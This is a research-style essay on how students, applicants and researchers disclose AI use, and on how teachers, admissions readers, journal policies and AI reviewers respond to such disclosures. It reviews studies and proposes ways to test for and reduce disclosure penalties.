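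One academic asked whether a student who produces equally good work without AI is more capable, and so deserves a higher grade. The student may well be more capable, but if the assignment is meant to measure what students can do alone, the teacher should prohibit AI. A teacher who permits it and then rewards students for avoiding it is grading them by a rule they haven't seen. The academics changed their minds when they heard that the guidelines allowed declared AI use, which suggests that some of these penalties come from habit.

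Luo and Dawson propose judging such penalties by their validity, meaning whether the mark reflects what the task is supposed to assess. On this view, a marker may deduct marks for AI use "if (and only if)" that use prevented the student from showing the required learning. Their example is a language student whose AI use hides how well they can write.

This principle doesn't protect a student who declares that AI did the analysis the task was meant to test, because the declaration doesn't show that the student can do the analysis. Students therefore need to know before they start which kinds of help will lower their marks.

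The interviews don't show how many marks students lose, or how much of the loss is due to the text itself. A lecturer commenting on the article wrote that they probably do mark AI work down because of its clichés, slightly incorrect references and common misconceptions. Those faults should also lower the mark of an essay written without AI.

To separate the two, teachers would have to mark the same work with and without a declaration. No published experiment appears to have tested this with students' coursework. Li and colleagues randomised whether raters were told about AI help with essays, but the raters were online participants who knew that crowd workers had written the texts. Goulas and colleagues studied teachers, but put the AI label on a grade instead of the student's work.

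*Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) came closest to testing disclosure. In the study, 214 university teachers evaluated the same social science paper, accompanied by a fictitious AI-detection report. The reports differed in the strength of their warnings and in their visual signs of risk. The study tests how teachers react when software flags a paper, which is closer to having AI use exposed than to disclosing it.

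A fairly simple experiment could test for a disclosure penalty in marking. Teachers could mark the same essay against their usual criteria, each seeing one of four statements: the student had no help, AI corrected the grammar, a human tutor corrected the grammar, or AI wrote the first draft. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 175 teachers per statement would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point penalty.

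### Why students stay silent

Many students don't declare their AI use even when they have to. At King's Business School in London, Chahna Gonsalves found that up to 74% of students failed to declare it, although declaration was mandatory. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, cites surveys in which the share of students declaring AI use at some institutions fell from over 90% to 32% within about a year. The drop probably doesn't mean that so many students stopped using AI.

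*Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 97 college students who used AI chatbots for academic work. Although 52 had permission to use AI, only 9 of the 97 always disclosed their use, so at least 43 students with permission did not always disclose it.

The 88 students who did not always disclose gave several reasons:

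| Reason or justification | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Others would judge them | 54% |
| They would be penalised | 44% |
| They wanted an advantage over their peers | 39% |
| It was cheating | 37% |
| AI is similar to tools such as Grammarly | 66% |
| Instructors also use AI to create assignments | 57% |

A promise not to penalise disclosure might reassure students who fear a lower mark, but it would give students who hide AI use to get ahead of classmates no reason to disclose it. Some students belong to both groups. The survey was small and some of its participants were recruited by word of mouth, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

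For *How does GenAI affect trust in teacher-student relationships?*, Luo (2024) interviewed 11 students, most of them future teachers, at a university that required an AI-use declaration with every assignment. One student's professor allowed ChatGPT for brainstorming, grammar, structure and feedback, but the student still worried that the professor would think they had used it too much. Others feared that a declaration would make them look dependent on AI or poor at English. In *Wording Matters*, one student expected instructors to see students who disclosed AI use as "lazy" and give them lower scores.

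The students Luo interviewed had to be open about using AI, but few professors had explained how they would mark work that involved it, and only teachers could see Turnitin's AI score. Luo calls this a lack of "two-way transparency". One student ran a course outline through a detector, concluded that AI had written most of it, and called the teacher a hypocrite for banning students from using AI. Luo notes that the detector could have been wrong.

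Teachers disagree about whether to disclose their own AI use. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one participant would always tell students. Another would disclose AI help with assessment but not with welcome notes or personal remarks, which are meant to show care. A student in the same study accepted AI-worded feedback if the teacher had read the work and made the judgement, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. A teacher could make this distinction clear by writing, "I read your essay and chose these points. AI helped me word them."

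Teachers' attitudes can also make disclosure easier or harder. One student in Luo's study felt comfortable acknowledging AI use to a professor who spent part of each class questioning ChatGPT and discussing its answers. Another thought that warnings about penalties for not declaring AI use made the use itself seem wrong, so students were more afraid to admit it.

Clear examples may help too. In *AIDetection* (2025), a writing instructor reports that students largely ignored a rule that allowed AI if they acknowledged it. The instructor gave them a quiz on when acknowledgement was necessary, and most struggled even with obvious cases. Many didn't realise that Grammarly's AI features counted. After the instructor corrected their answers and made them report past use, the students acknowledged AI properly in later work. But they had also just learned that the instructor could spot undisclosed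 use, so fear of exposure may have mattered as much as the quiz.

### ChatGPT and the paid admissions coach

The education company Kaplan (2025) surveyed more than 200 American admissions officers and found that most colleges had no official policy on AI in application essays. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that 68% had no policy, 30% banned it and 2% allowed it, but that half of the officers viewed AI-assisted essays unfavourably. An applicant who discloses AI help to a college without a policy may therefore give a sceptical reader a reason to mark them down.

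Existing university rules on applicants' use of AI conflict. In 2024, Klein reported that Caltech accepted AI help with brainstorming and grammar, while Brown did not permit AI under any circumstances. Georgia Tech advised applicants to treat AI as they would a human collaborator.

Readers in the foundry10 experiment rated the student who used ChatGPT lower than the one who had a paid coach. The average ratings below come from Thacker's (2026) summary of the foundry10 report in *AI in College Admissions Research*, published by a company that reviews application essays.

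| Rating out of 5 | Alone | Paid coach | ChatGPT | Extra fall for ChatGPT compared with a coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.98 | 3.68 | 3.09 | 0.59 |
| Competence | 4.04 | 3.86 | 3.42 | 0.44 |
| Ethics | 4.04 | 3.57 | 2.86 | 0.71 |
| Likability | 3.65 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 0.28 |

Help from a coach lowered the authenticity rating by 0.30 points, and help from ChatGPT lowered it by 0.59 points more. About a third of the fall for ChatGPT was therefore a penalty that also applied to students with a human helper. For the other ratings, the share was between a quarter and two-fifths. If the experiment had compared only ChatGPT with no help, the whole fall would have looked like a penalty for using AI.

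*How Readers Evaluate AI-Assisted Essays* (Thacker, 2026) also reports that varying the applicant's name to suggest different races and genders did not change the penalty.

Readers may have penalized help from a coach less than help from ChatGPT because they assumed the coach did less. The descriptions listed the same tasks, but "refining content" could mean asking the student questions or rewriting the paragraph. Thacker suggests that readers assumed ChatGPT had done more than the description stated, as readers of AI-labelled headlines did. If so, showing readers which sentences each helper changed should reduce the difference between the two penalties.

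Jennifer Rubin, who led the research, gave GeekWire another explanation, which is that people see students who use AI as taking a shortcut instead of building skills. That would be a good reason to worry about AI use in a class exercise, but an application essay is supposed to tell a college about the applicant. AI can make that harder, and so can a coach who polishes the final draft.

Custom probably also matters. Colleges allow paid coaches, and nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had hired a private consultant, according to Klein. A reader who believes that ChatGPT is against the rules has some reason to give a lower rating for ethics. That belief explains the authenticity rating less well, since a college's permission doesn't make an essay sound more like the student.

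Unequal access can't explain the harsher judgement of ChatGPT, because participants rated it as more accessible than a coach. If readers had mainly cared about equal chances for poorer applicants, they should have been harder on the coach. One coaching service Klein describes charges $1,500 to $4,800 and promises to revise essays with the student as often as necessary.

These findings do not show how admissions officers would treat a full application. The teachers in the experiment may also have applied a stricter standard to students than to themselves. GeekWire reports that about 31% of the teachers foundry10 surveyed had used AI to write recommendation letters, and that teachers saw their own use as an ethical way to save time.

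### Admissions essays and family income

Poorer applicants might gain the most from AI, since fewer of them can afford a coach. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, using 81,663 applications to a selective American university between 2020 and 2024. They classed applicants as lower-income if they received an application fee waiver for financial need.

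Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so the study estimated it from the wording of their essays. It scored each essay from 0 (like human essays from before ChatGPT) to 1 (like essays by GPT-4o). In the 2024 admissions cycle, the average score was 0.102 for lower-income applicants and 0.080 for the others. Similar shares of both groups showed no sign of AI, but 22.7% of lower-income applicants were in the highest category of estimated use, compared with 18.7% of the others.

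Higher AI scores went with lower chances of admission, even among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds. At a score of 0.13, where the highest category begins, the odds of admission were about 11% lower for higher-income applicants and 22% lower for lower-income applicants. (Lee and colleagues counted a place on the waiting list as admission.)

The difference looks smaller in percentage points. In 2024, 26.3% of higher-income applicants and 12.3% of lower-income applicants were successful. Applying the odds to those rates would reduce them to 24.0% and 9.8% respectively. Both groups lose roughly 2.5 points, but for lower-income applicants that is a fifth of their original chance.

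The gap in success rates between the groups grew from 10.7 points before ChatGPT to 14.0 points in 2024. ChatGPT does not account for all of this growth. The groups' trends had already begun to diverge in 2022, probably because of changes to test requirements during the pandemic, and a Supreme Court case on race in admissions also changed the process. Lee and colleagues therefore present their results as associations.

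It is also unclear why a high AI score was associated with a larger fall in the odds of admission for poorer applicants. Admissions readers may be more suspicious of polished prose from an applicant with few advantages. But the lower-income applicants who used AI also wrote shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary, and length alone accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the difference. Lee and colleagues think deeper judgements about authenticity probably played a part, but they had no record of what the readers thought.

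In foundry10's survey, by contrast, poorer students were less likely to report using AI for their essays. According to Thacker, 22% of students from households earning under $50,000 said they had, compared with 40% of those from households earning $75,000 to $100,000. Poorer students may have been less willing to admit using AI, or fewer of them may use it nationally while those who do rely on it more heavily. Lee and colleagues studied applicants to only one university, who may also be unusual.

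### Three assignments

A language exam, a history essay and a personal statement measure different things, so the relevance of AI use differs among them.

A French exam measures whether a student can write French, so AI translation or grammar correction removes the evidence the examiner needs. A declaration doesn't restore it, because an examiner who is told that AI corrected the verbs still can't tell which verbs the student knew. The sensible rule is to ban AI and have students write under supervision, with exceptions for aids that a disabled student needs and that don't supply the French.

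A single deduction for "using AI" would treat a student who declares that AI tidied the prose the same as one who declares that it proposed the argument. Teachers usually mark a history essay on several criteria, for example with 40 marks for the argument, 40 for the use of sources and 20 for the writing. If AI tidied the prose, the teacher may question the 20 marks for writing but has no reason to lower the other 80. If AI proposed the argument, the 40 marks for argument are in doubt, and the teacher can ask the student to defend it before deciding.

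The personal statement is the hardest case because colleges rarely explain what they want from it. It can provide facts about an applicant's life, show how they think, or serve as a sample of their writing. AI help with wording hardly matters for the facts, which a school counsellor can often confirm. It matters a good deal for a writing sample, but so does help from a coach or parent. The father of one applicant Klein interviewed edited more than 70 essays for them. A college that wants unaided writing should ask applicants to write under supervision. If it accepts human editing of the statement, it has little reason to penalise the same editing by AI.

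### Remedies and their costs

Supervised writing gives the clearest evidence of what a student can do alone, and it removes most of the need for declarations because there is little AI use to declare. But a two-hour exam leaves no time for archival research, and slow writers may do badly for reasons unrelated to their ability in history.

An oral follow-up keeps the long essay and tests whether the student understands it. The teacher might ask why the student trusted one source over another, or what evidence would change the conclusion. A student who is nervous or speaking a second language could explain an essay poorly even if they wrote it alone, so the questions should be about content, not delivery. Oral exams also take a lot of time. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that an AI voice agent conducted a final exam at New York University. Using an agent saves staff time but adds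 another AI judgement for students to question.

Universities can also withhold declarations from markers, so that markers can't penalise students for declaring AI use honestly, although they may still be suspicious of an AI-like style. The table gives rough costs for an invented course with 200 students.

| Remedy | Extra staff time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour supervised essay, one invigilator per 50 students | 8 hours | Little time for research or revision |
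| 15-minute oral follow-up for everyone | 50 hours | Can disadvantage anxious students |
| 15-minute oral follow-up for a random fifth | 10 hours | Leaves most essays unchecked |
| Someone other than the marker spends 3 minutes on each declaration | 10 hours | Can't show whether a declaration is true |

Separate declarations and random oral checks work better together than either does alone. Even a one-in-five chance of having to explain the essay gives a self-interested student a reason to be honest about permitted AI use, provided that declaring it doesn't lower the mark. The same check may not be enough to outweigh the benefit of staying silent if students still lose marks for declaring.

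Keeping a student's AI declaration from the marker entirely doesn't work when the AI use bears on the learning outcome, such as when AI supplied a history student's argument. The marker could instead record a mark for each criterion before seeing the declaration, then read it and change only the marks it affects, giving a written reason. If AI only tidied the student's prose, the marks for argument and sources would stay the same, and the student could appeal if the marker lowered either.

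## Disclosure rules in journals and conferences

A journal reviewer mainly has to decide whether a paper's claims hold up, whereas a teacher often marks an essay to find out what the student can do. The reviewer still has all the evidence needed if AI corrected a researcher's English, but has something extra to check if AI analysed the data. Many journals require authors to disclose both kinds of help, but at least one leading medical journal has stopped asking about language correction.

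### What the rules require

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In 2023 the committee told authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, according to MDedge. It has since added a separate section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). Journal Metrics reports that this section prohibits listing an AI tool as an author and requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit.

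The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, also rules out AI authors. COPE's *Authorship and AI tools* explains that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors who use AI to write text, make images or analyse data must say so in the methods section or a similar section.

Publishers add rules of their own. The JAMA Network, a large publisher of medical journals, updated its guidance in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors must describe their AI use specifically in the acknowledgments, and may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters to the editor. JMIR Publications, another medical publisher, asks authors in its 2023 guidance, *Best Practices for Using AI Tools*, to describe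 AI in the methods section if it was part of the study design and in the acknowledgments if it generated content for the manuscript. Authors who used no generative AI have to say so in the cover letter.

The machine learning conference ICLR requires authors to disclose help from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, writing proofs and interpreting results. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* only recommends disclosure for other tasks, including brainstorming, finding literature and editing for readability. The mandatory disclosure section doesn't count towards the page limit, and authors can start from a sample statement.

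The list has some odd results. It requires disclosure when AI translates text, but only recommends it when AI drafts parts of the paper. The economist who dictated her argument in Portuguese would have to disclose the translation, while a colleague who had an AI draft the introduction from notes would not have to disclose that. Disclosure is also required for "implement methods" but only recommended for "create or edit software code", although in machine learning these are often the same job.

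ICLR is stricter with reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who have AI generate or edit any part of a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. The conference can then compare the two texts, which it can't do with a typical author's statement.

Authors who submit to several journals have to learn several sets of rules. The International Science Council (2026) and its partners, including COPE and the publishers' association STM, are preparing a global reporting standard. They held a second round of consultation on it between July and October 2026. They want the standard to cover every research task that might influence a study's results, interpretation or reporting.

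### What the rules are for

Authors are responsible for a paper whether or not they disclose anything, though editors often justify disclosure by pointing to that responsibility. ICLR treats a substantial falsehood produced by an LLM as the authors' own ethics violation and may reject the paper without review. A disclosure statement may remind authors that they are responsible.

Reproducibility is a better reason for disclosure when AI took part in the research. Another team can't repeat an analysis without knowing that a model sorted the interview transcripts, which model it was and how the authors checked its output. Writing for JMIR Publications, Leung (2026) argues in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* that authors should report such uses as they would any other research instrument. This argument doesn't apply to using AI to polish sentences,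 because nobody needs to repeat the polishing to test the result.

The remaining reason is trust. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* argues that readers deserve a warning about AI-written text even when authors take responsibility for it, because no author can fully verify where an AI model's wording came from. A reader who knows that AI drafted the literature review can check for copied phrases and misdescribed studies. But a warning helps only if it is accurate and most authors give it.

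### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

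To estimate AI use, He and Bu looked at groups of papers instead of classifying each one. Their main method, maximum likelihood estimation, finds the share of AI text that makes the observed writing most probable. As a simplified example, suppose the word "intricate" appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of AI-written ones. If 2% of the sentences in a group of papers contain it, the best estimate is that AI wrote a quarter of the sentences. A real estimate combines many such clues. He and Bu checked their estimates with two other methods based on word frequencies and with ZeroGPT, an online detector.

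Estimated AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. It grew faster in the physical sciences than in other fields, and in countries where English is not the main language than in those where it is.

The study's title calls this a failure, but nearly all the policies required disclosure and did not ban AI, so authors could comply and still use AI as much as they liked. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so they counted a journal that adopted one in late 2024 as having a policy throughout. That would hide some of any effect the policies had.

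Low disclosure is a more serious problem for the rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when estimated AI use was still about 40 times as high.

The 40 to 1 ratio is rough. It compares a share of AI content, which must have been about 17%, with a share of papers. If AI wrote half the text in each paper where authors used it, 34% of papers would have involved AI, and the ratio would be about 80 to 1. But the method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and some journals don't require authors to disclose grammar checks. If two-thirds of AI use needed no disclosure, the 40 to 1 ratio would fall to about 13 to 1. The method can also misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of second-language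 writers, as AI text.

He and Bu may have missed some disclosures too. They report statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but journals often ask for a separate statement just before the references, and a few collect the information only in a cover letter or submission form. Their full-text sample also overrepresented open-access papers because they couldn't retrieve every paper. Correcting for these problems would probably not eliminate a gap of 40 to 1.

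Other counts are higher, especially those based on what authors tell editors when they submit.

| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| 75,172 full-text papers published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| 1,998 radiology papers in Elsevier journals | 1.7% |
| More than 105,000 submissions to JAMA Network journals, 2023 to 2025 | 3.3% |
| More than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals, 2024 | 5.7% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

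The JAMA and BMJ figures come from MedPage Today (2026). Both publishers required authors to disclose AI use, but Roy Perlis, a JAMA Network editor who led one of the studies, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) reports that 62% of researchers say they have used AI at some point in research or publishing.

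The 64% figure for ICLR comes from Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), which Leysen and colleagues cite. Nearly all of those statements mentioned editing or polishing. ICLR had told authors to disclose any LLM use, but did not require a section on it until the following year. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 submissions to the 2027 conference and found none in which the authors reported using no AI.

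Machine learning researchers may disclose more because AI is their subject and colleagues who use it themselves are less likely to disapprove. ICLR's rules may also help, since they specify exactly what to report. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. A medical journal could test the second explanation by giving half its authors ICLR's task list and the other half a general question about AI use.

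Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the failure to disclose AI use in other fields. *The Transparency Paradox* (BaHammam, 2025) describes a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers. About 90% thought it acceptable to edit a paper with AI, but 35% saw no need to disclose it and 55% wanted some form of acknowledgment. Of the 28% who had used AI for editing, most had not disclosed it.

### How people judge scientific work that used AI

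Authors also fear that disclosure will lower their ratings, and a widely repeated figure seems to justify that fear. Castellacci and colleagues write that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They cite BaHammam, who ran no experiment and attributes the figure to Li and colleagues (2024). BaHammam mentions that Li and colleagues studied argumentative essays, but in the same sentence calls the effect a fall in "perceived manuscript quality".

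In the experiment described earlier, ratings of AI-drafted essays fell by 0.32 stars among raters who were confident in their own writing. None of the texts was a scientific manuscript, so the figure is weak evidence about peer review.

Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked about science, but their participants were members of the public. In their experiment, as described in Mirończuk's *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. They thought delegating to the model was less morally acceptable, trusted a researcher who did so less to oversee future projects, and expected less accurate work. The comparison with a student shows that people weren't only objecting to delegation. But participants didn't know whether the researcher had checked the output, which is one of the first things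 a reviewer would want to know.

In a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, summarised by Leysen and colleagues, machine learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by an LLM and one edited by an LLM. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version as the best. This is some evidence against a penalty for disclosed AI editing. However, having to guess may have made the other experts suspicious of every version. If so, their ratings are a poor guide to how reviewers judge a paper with no disclosure statement.

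Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that decisions to accept scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had generated the text. This finding concerns the writing itself, and a label can still hurt an abstract that is judged well on its wording. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied real peer review and found that reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when they contained detectable AI text, but that strong papers were unaffected. People who write weak papers may use AI differently, so something other than the text may have lowered the ratings.

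Authors most need to know whether a reviewer would rate the same paper lower because of its disclosure statement. In November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this with human reviewers.

A large conference could test for a disclosure penalty without deceiving anyone by hiding the AI-use statement from a random half of reviewers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on ICLR's ten-point scale, about 700 independent reviews in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point penalty. AAAI-26, another AI conference, fully reviewed 22,977 papers. Even if only 15% of its authors had reported heavy AI use, it would have had more than enough reviews for the test.

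### Six AI reviewers

Conferences have begun to use AI in reviewing. AAAI-26 attached an AI-generated review to every fully reviewed paper, and the people deciding on the paper could see that review. Leysen and colleagues therefore tested how AI reviewers respond to a disclosure statement.

They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of the AI-use section. The new statements closely followed real ones, except for the two extremes:

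| Level | What the statement said |
|---|---|
| No AI | The authors used no generative AI |
| Writing | AI checked grammar and polished the text |
| Code | AI also wrote experimental code, which the authors reviewed |
| Research help | AI gave feedback on the design, implemented methods and helped interpret results |
| Research agent | AI planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, and the authors reviewed each step |
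| AI author | AI did everything, including developing the ideas |

Three more versions named the research agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Six AI reviewers then filled in a review form based on ICLR's, with ratings from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that gives a probability for each possible rating. Each reviewer judged each of its assigned versions twice, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

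The table shows the average change in rating compared with the "no AI" statement. The language models gave these ratings without first writing a review. Jev's figures are for the rating to which it assigned the highest probability.

| AI reviewer | Writing | Research agent | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
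| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

No reviewer reliably penalised writing help, and the four that also saw the statements about code and research help didn't penalise those either. The estimates were fairly precise, with 95% confidence intervals that included a drop of at most 0.21 points for any of these statements. For the research agent, only Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave lower scores that were statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. All six reviewers penalised the AI author.

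The language models penalised the research agent less when they wrote a review first. Argon's penalty fell from 0.48 points to 0.32 and Sonnet's from 0.19 to 0.13, while Haiku, Flash and Pro showed almost no penalty. Perhaps a model that has just described a paper's strengths and weaknesses relies less on the disclosure statement. The penalty also depended on which agent was named. Flash took off 0.27 points when the agent was ChatGPT, a reliable penalty, but only 0.12 when it was Gemini.

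These results come from one wording for each level, and the wordings differed in more than how much the AI did. The AI author statement was the only one describing AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the content. Some of its large penalty may therefore be for that omission, which gives reviewers good reason to worry.

The research agent statement was also more explicit than most real ones. Authors usually write that AI "assisted" with experiments, which can mean anything from fixing one script to running the whole study. Since the reviewers accepted "assistance" but some penalised the use of an agent, authors have an incentive to choose the vaguer word. ICLR would then be unable to tell which papers most needed checking, even if every author submitted a statement.

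The language models ran at a low reasoning setting, and none came from OpenAI. A conference that plans to use a different model as a reviewer, or let it reason for longer, would have to test again. This is cheap, since the whole experiment cost about $1,380 at list prices.

### How a small penalty can reject a paper

A fall of 0.19 points out of 10 can affect whether a paper is accepted, because conferences accept papers by rank and many papers have nearly the same rating. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates all the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted, matching ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. They then replaced the "no AI" statement with the research agent statement on one accepted paper at a time, leaving "no AI" on all the others.

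Some accepted papers would be rejected in a second review anyway, because the reviewers are not fully consistent. Beyond those, the agent statement caused Sonnet to reject another 18% of the accepted papers (about seven of 41), Argon another 16% and Jev another 13%. When Sonnet and Argon wrote a review first, the figures fell to 10% and 8%, and Sonnet's 10% was no longer statistically reliable.

The number of papers rejected because they disclosed AI use depends on how the penalty is spread across papers, as well as on its average size. Suppose a conference accepts 40 papers, ten of which score less than 0.2 points above the best rejected paper. If disclosure lowers every paper's score by exactly 0.2 points, any of those ten would lose its place by disclosing, and the other 30 would be safe. If disclosure instead lowers one paper in ten by 2 points, the average penalty is still 0.2, but about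 four of the 40 would be rejected, and a paper well above the cutoff could be among them.

The effect of disclosure also depends on whether a conference uses Jev's most likely rating or its average rating. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely rating is 8 and the average is 7.2. If disclosure changes the chances to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the average drops to 7.1, which may be below the cut-off. When Leysen and colleagues ranked papers by Jev's average, the agent statement led to the rejection of an extra 77% of the accepted papers, compared with 13% under the most likely rating. No current review form allows such fine ratings, but the 77% result is a reason for caution in designing a form that does.

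The simulation shows the worst case for an author, in which nobody else discloses. If every paper lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. At ICLR 2027, 24 of the 160 statements reported that AI had done research work largely on its own, so an honest author in that group would still be competing mostly with papers that reported less.

Human decisions are also inconsistent. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, two separate committees judged the same 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. Chance may therefore affect whether a paper is accepted more than a disclosure statement does. Unlike chance, which affects all authors alike, a disclosure penalty affects only those who are honest about using AI.

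### Which uses authors should have to disclose

Castellacci and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. They argue that voluntary rules will produce too little disclosure, because disclosing disadvantages the author but benefits the whole research system. This is a good reason for a common rule, but most of the journals He and Bu studied already had a mandatory one, and hardly any authors visibly complied. Making the rule stricter won't help much unless someone can check the statements.

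Disclosures are hard to check. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, points out that a detector can't tell whether someone took an argument from an LLM and then wrote every sentence themselves. Journals could demand the full record of prompts and replies, but *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that this would lead some otherwise honest researchers to declare nothing. Even modest use during an ordinary writing project can produce hundreds of prompts, which may take hours to organise.

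Resnik and Hosseini (2026) would require less disclosure. As Mirończuk summarises their proposal, disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that it produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. Authors could choose whether to disclose editing, brainstorming or help with finding references, and wouldn't need to mention incidental uses, such as a suggested phrase. BaHammam proposes four levels of disclosure, from none for grammar correction and translation to full documentation when AI supplies a paper's central ideas.

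A threshold spares authors from reporting trivial help, but they have to know whether their use of AI crosses it. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI edits a text but not when it checks grammar, and that the difference is unclear. Journals also rarely explain how disclosure will affect the evaluation. An author may fear that polished English will be rated lower if they disclose AI use, and also that awkward English will make the journal ask why they didn't use AI.

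The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) treats AI used for writing as a tool that authors need not disclose, and AI used to conduct research as a method that they must report, according to *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era* (Cademartiri, 2026). JACC's editor, Harlan Krumholz, explained the policy in a 2026 editorial. The policy appears to have changed, since the American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) cited JACC as an example of a journal requiring authors to disclose AI writing.

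Cademartiri supports the policy partly because he thinks it is fairer. A researcher who needs AI to write good English would have to label that help, while a native speaker has the same advantage without having anything to declare. Turner adds that such labels will come to seem outdated, as a 1990s declaration of spellchecking would now. He still requires AI statements from his own students because he wants to know what they practised, although he doubts that even an accurate statement shows what they learned.

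The proposals disagree most about translation and drafting.

| What AI did | ICLR 2027 | Resnik and Hosseini | BaHammam | JACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited for clarity | Recommended | Optional | Brief acknowledgment | Not required |
| Translated the text | Required | Depends on whether it "directly shapes the text" | Not required | Not required |
| Drafted a section | Recommended | Required | Detailed account | Not required if only a writing tool |
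| Interpreted the results | Required | Required | Full documentation | Required if it counts as research |

The evidence supports JACC on routine editing. In the ICLR experiment, disclosing that AI had polished the text did no detectable harm, but it gave reviewers very little information, because so many authors in that field could say the same. In fields where readers are more suspicious, the same disclosure might do harm without being more informative. Authors who want to acknowledge the help can still do so, as *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

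JACC's distinction between writing and research works less well for a paper's discussion section, where authors say what their results mean. If a researcher asks an AI to "write up" a table of results, and the AI suggests that a drug works better in older patients, it has helped with both the writing and the research. The researcher might honestly regard this as help with writing and disclose nothing.

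### Whether the authors can defend their claims

Mirończuk calls it cognitive delegation when a researcher uses an AI's output to decide which claims, sources, methods or interpretations to accept. Formatting and language editing are routine delegation because they ordinarily don't affect those decisions. The same task can be either. For example, asking an AI for a list of possible references is routine if the author reads and judges each one and doesn't assume the list is complete, but it is cognitive delegation if the author lets the AI decide which studies matter.

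He considers cognitive delegation acceptable as long as the authors can understand, justify and defend the claims it shaped, even if they couldn't have produced the analysis from scratch. He expects each author to defend only their own part of the paper, because requiring everyone to defend all of it would rule out many human collaborations. For example, a statistician should be able to defend the statistics, and a surgeon the account of the operation.

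A disclosure statement can't show whether authors checked what AI gave them. Two authors may both write that AI suggested some of their references, though one read them all and the other read none. Mirończuk presents his standard as a guide for researchers, not as another form to fill in, but an editor could still test whether authors meet it by asking why they chose one statistical method over another. A written reply would be weak evidence, since AI could write that too.

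A short conversation would be better evidence, but it takes a lot of time. At a hypothetical conference with 10,000 submissions, a 15-minute call about every paper would take 2,500 hours. Calling authors about a random tenth of the accepted papers would take about 70 hours at ICLR's acceptance rate. Calls would also put nervous speakers and those with weaker spoken English at a disadvantage, so the caller should let them answer through an interpreter or a coauthor.

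### Keeping the statement from reviewers

Journals can also collect disclosures without showing them to reviewers. Leysen and colleagues suggest this for AI reviewers, and compare it with hiding authors' names. The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, although nobody yet knows how much they penalize disclosed AI use. An editor could withhold the statement during review and publish it with the accepted paper, so readers would still learn how the authors used AI.

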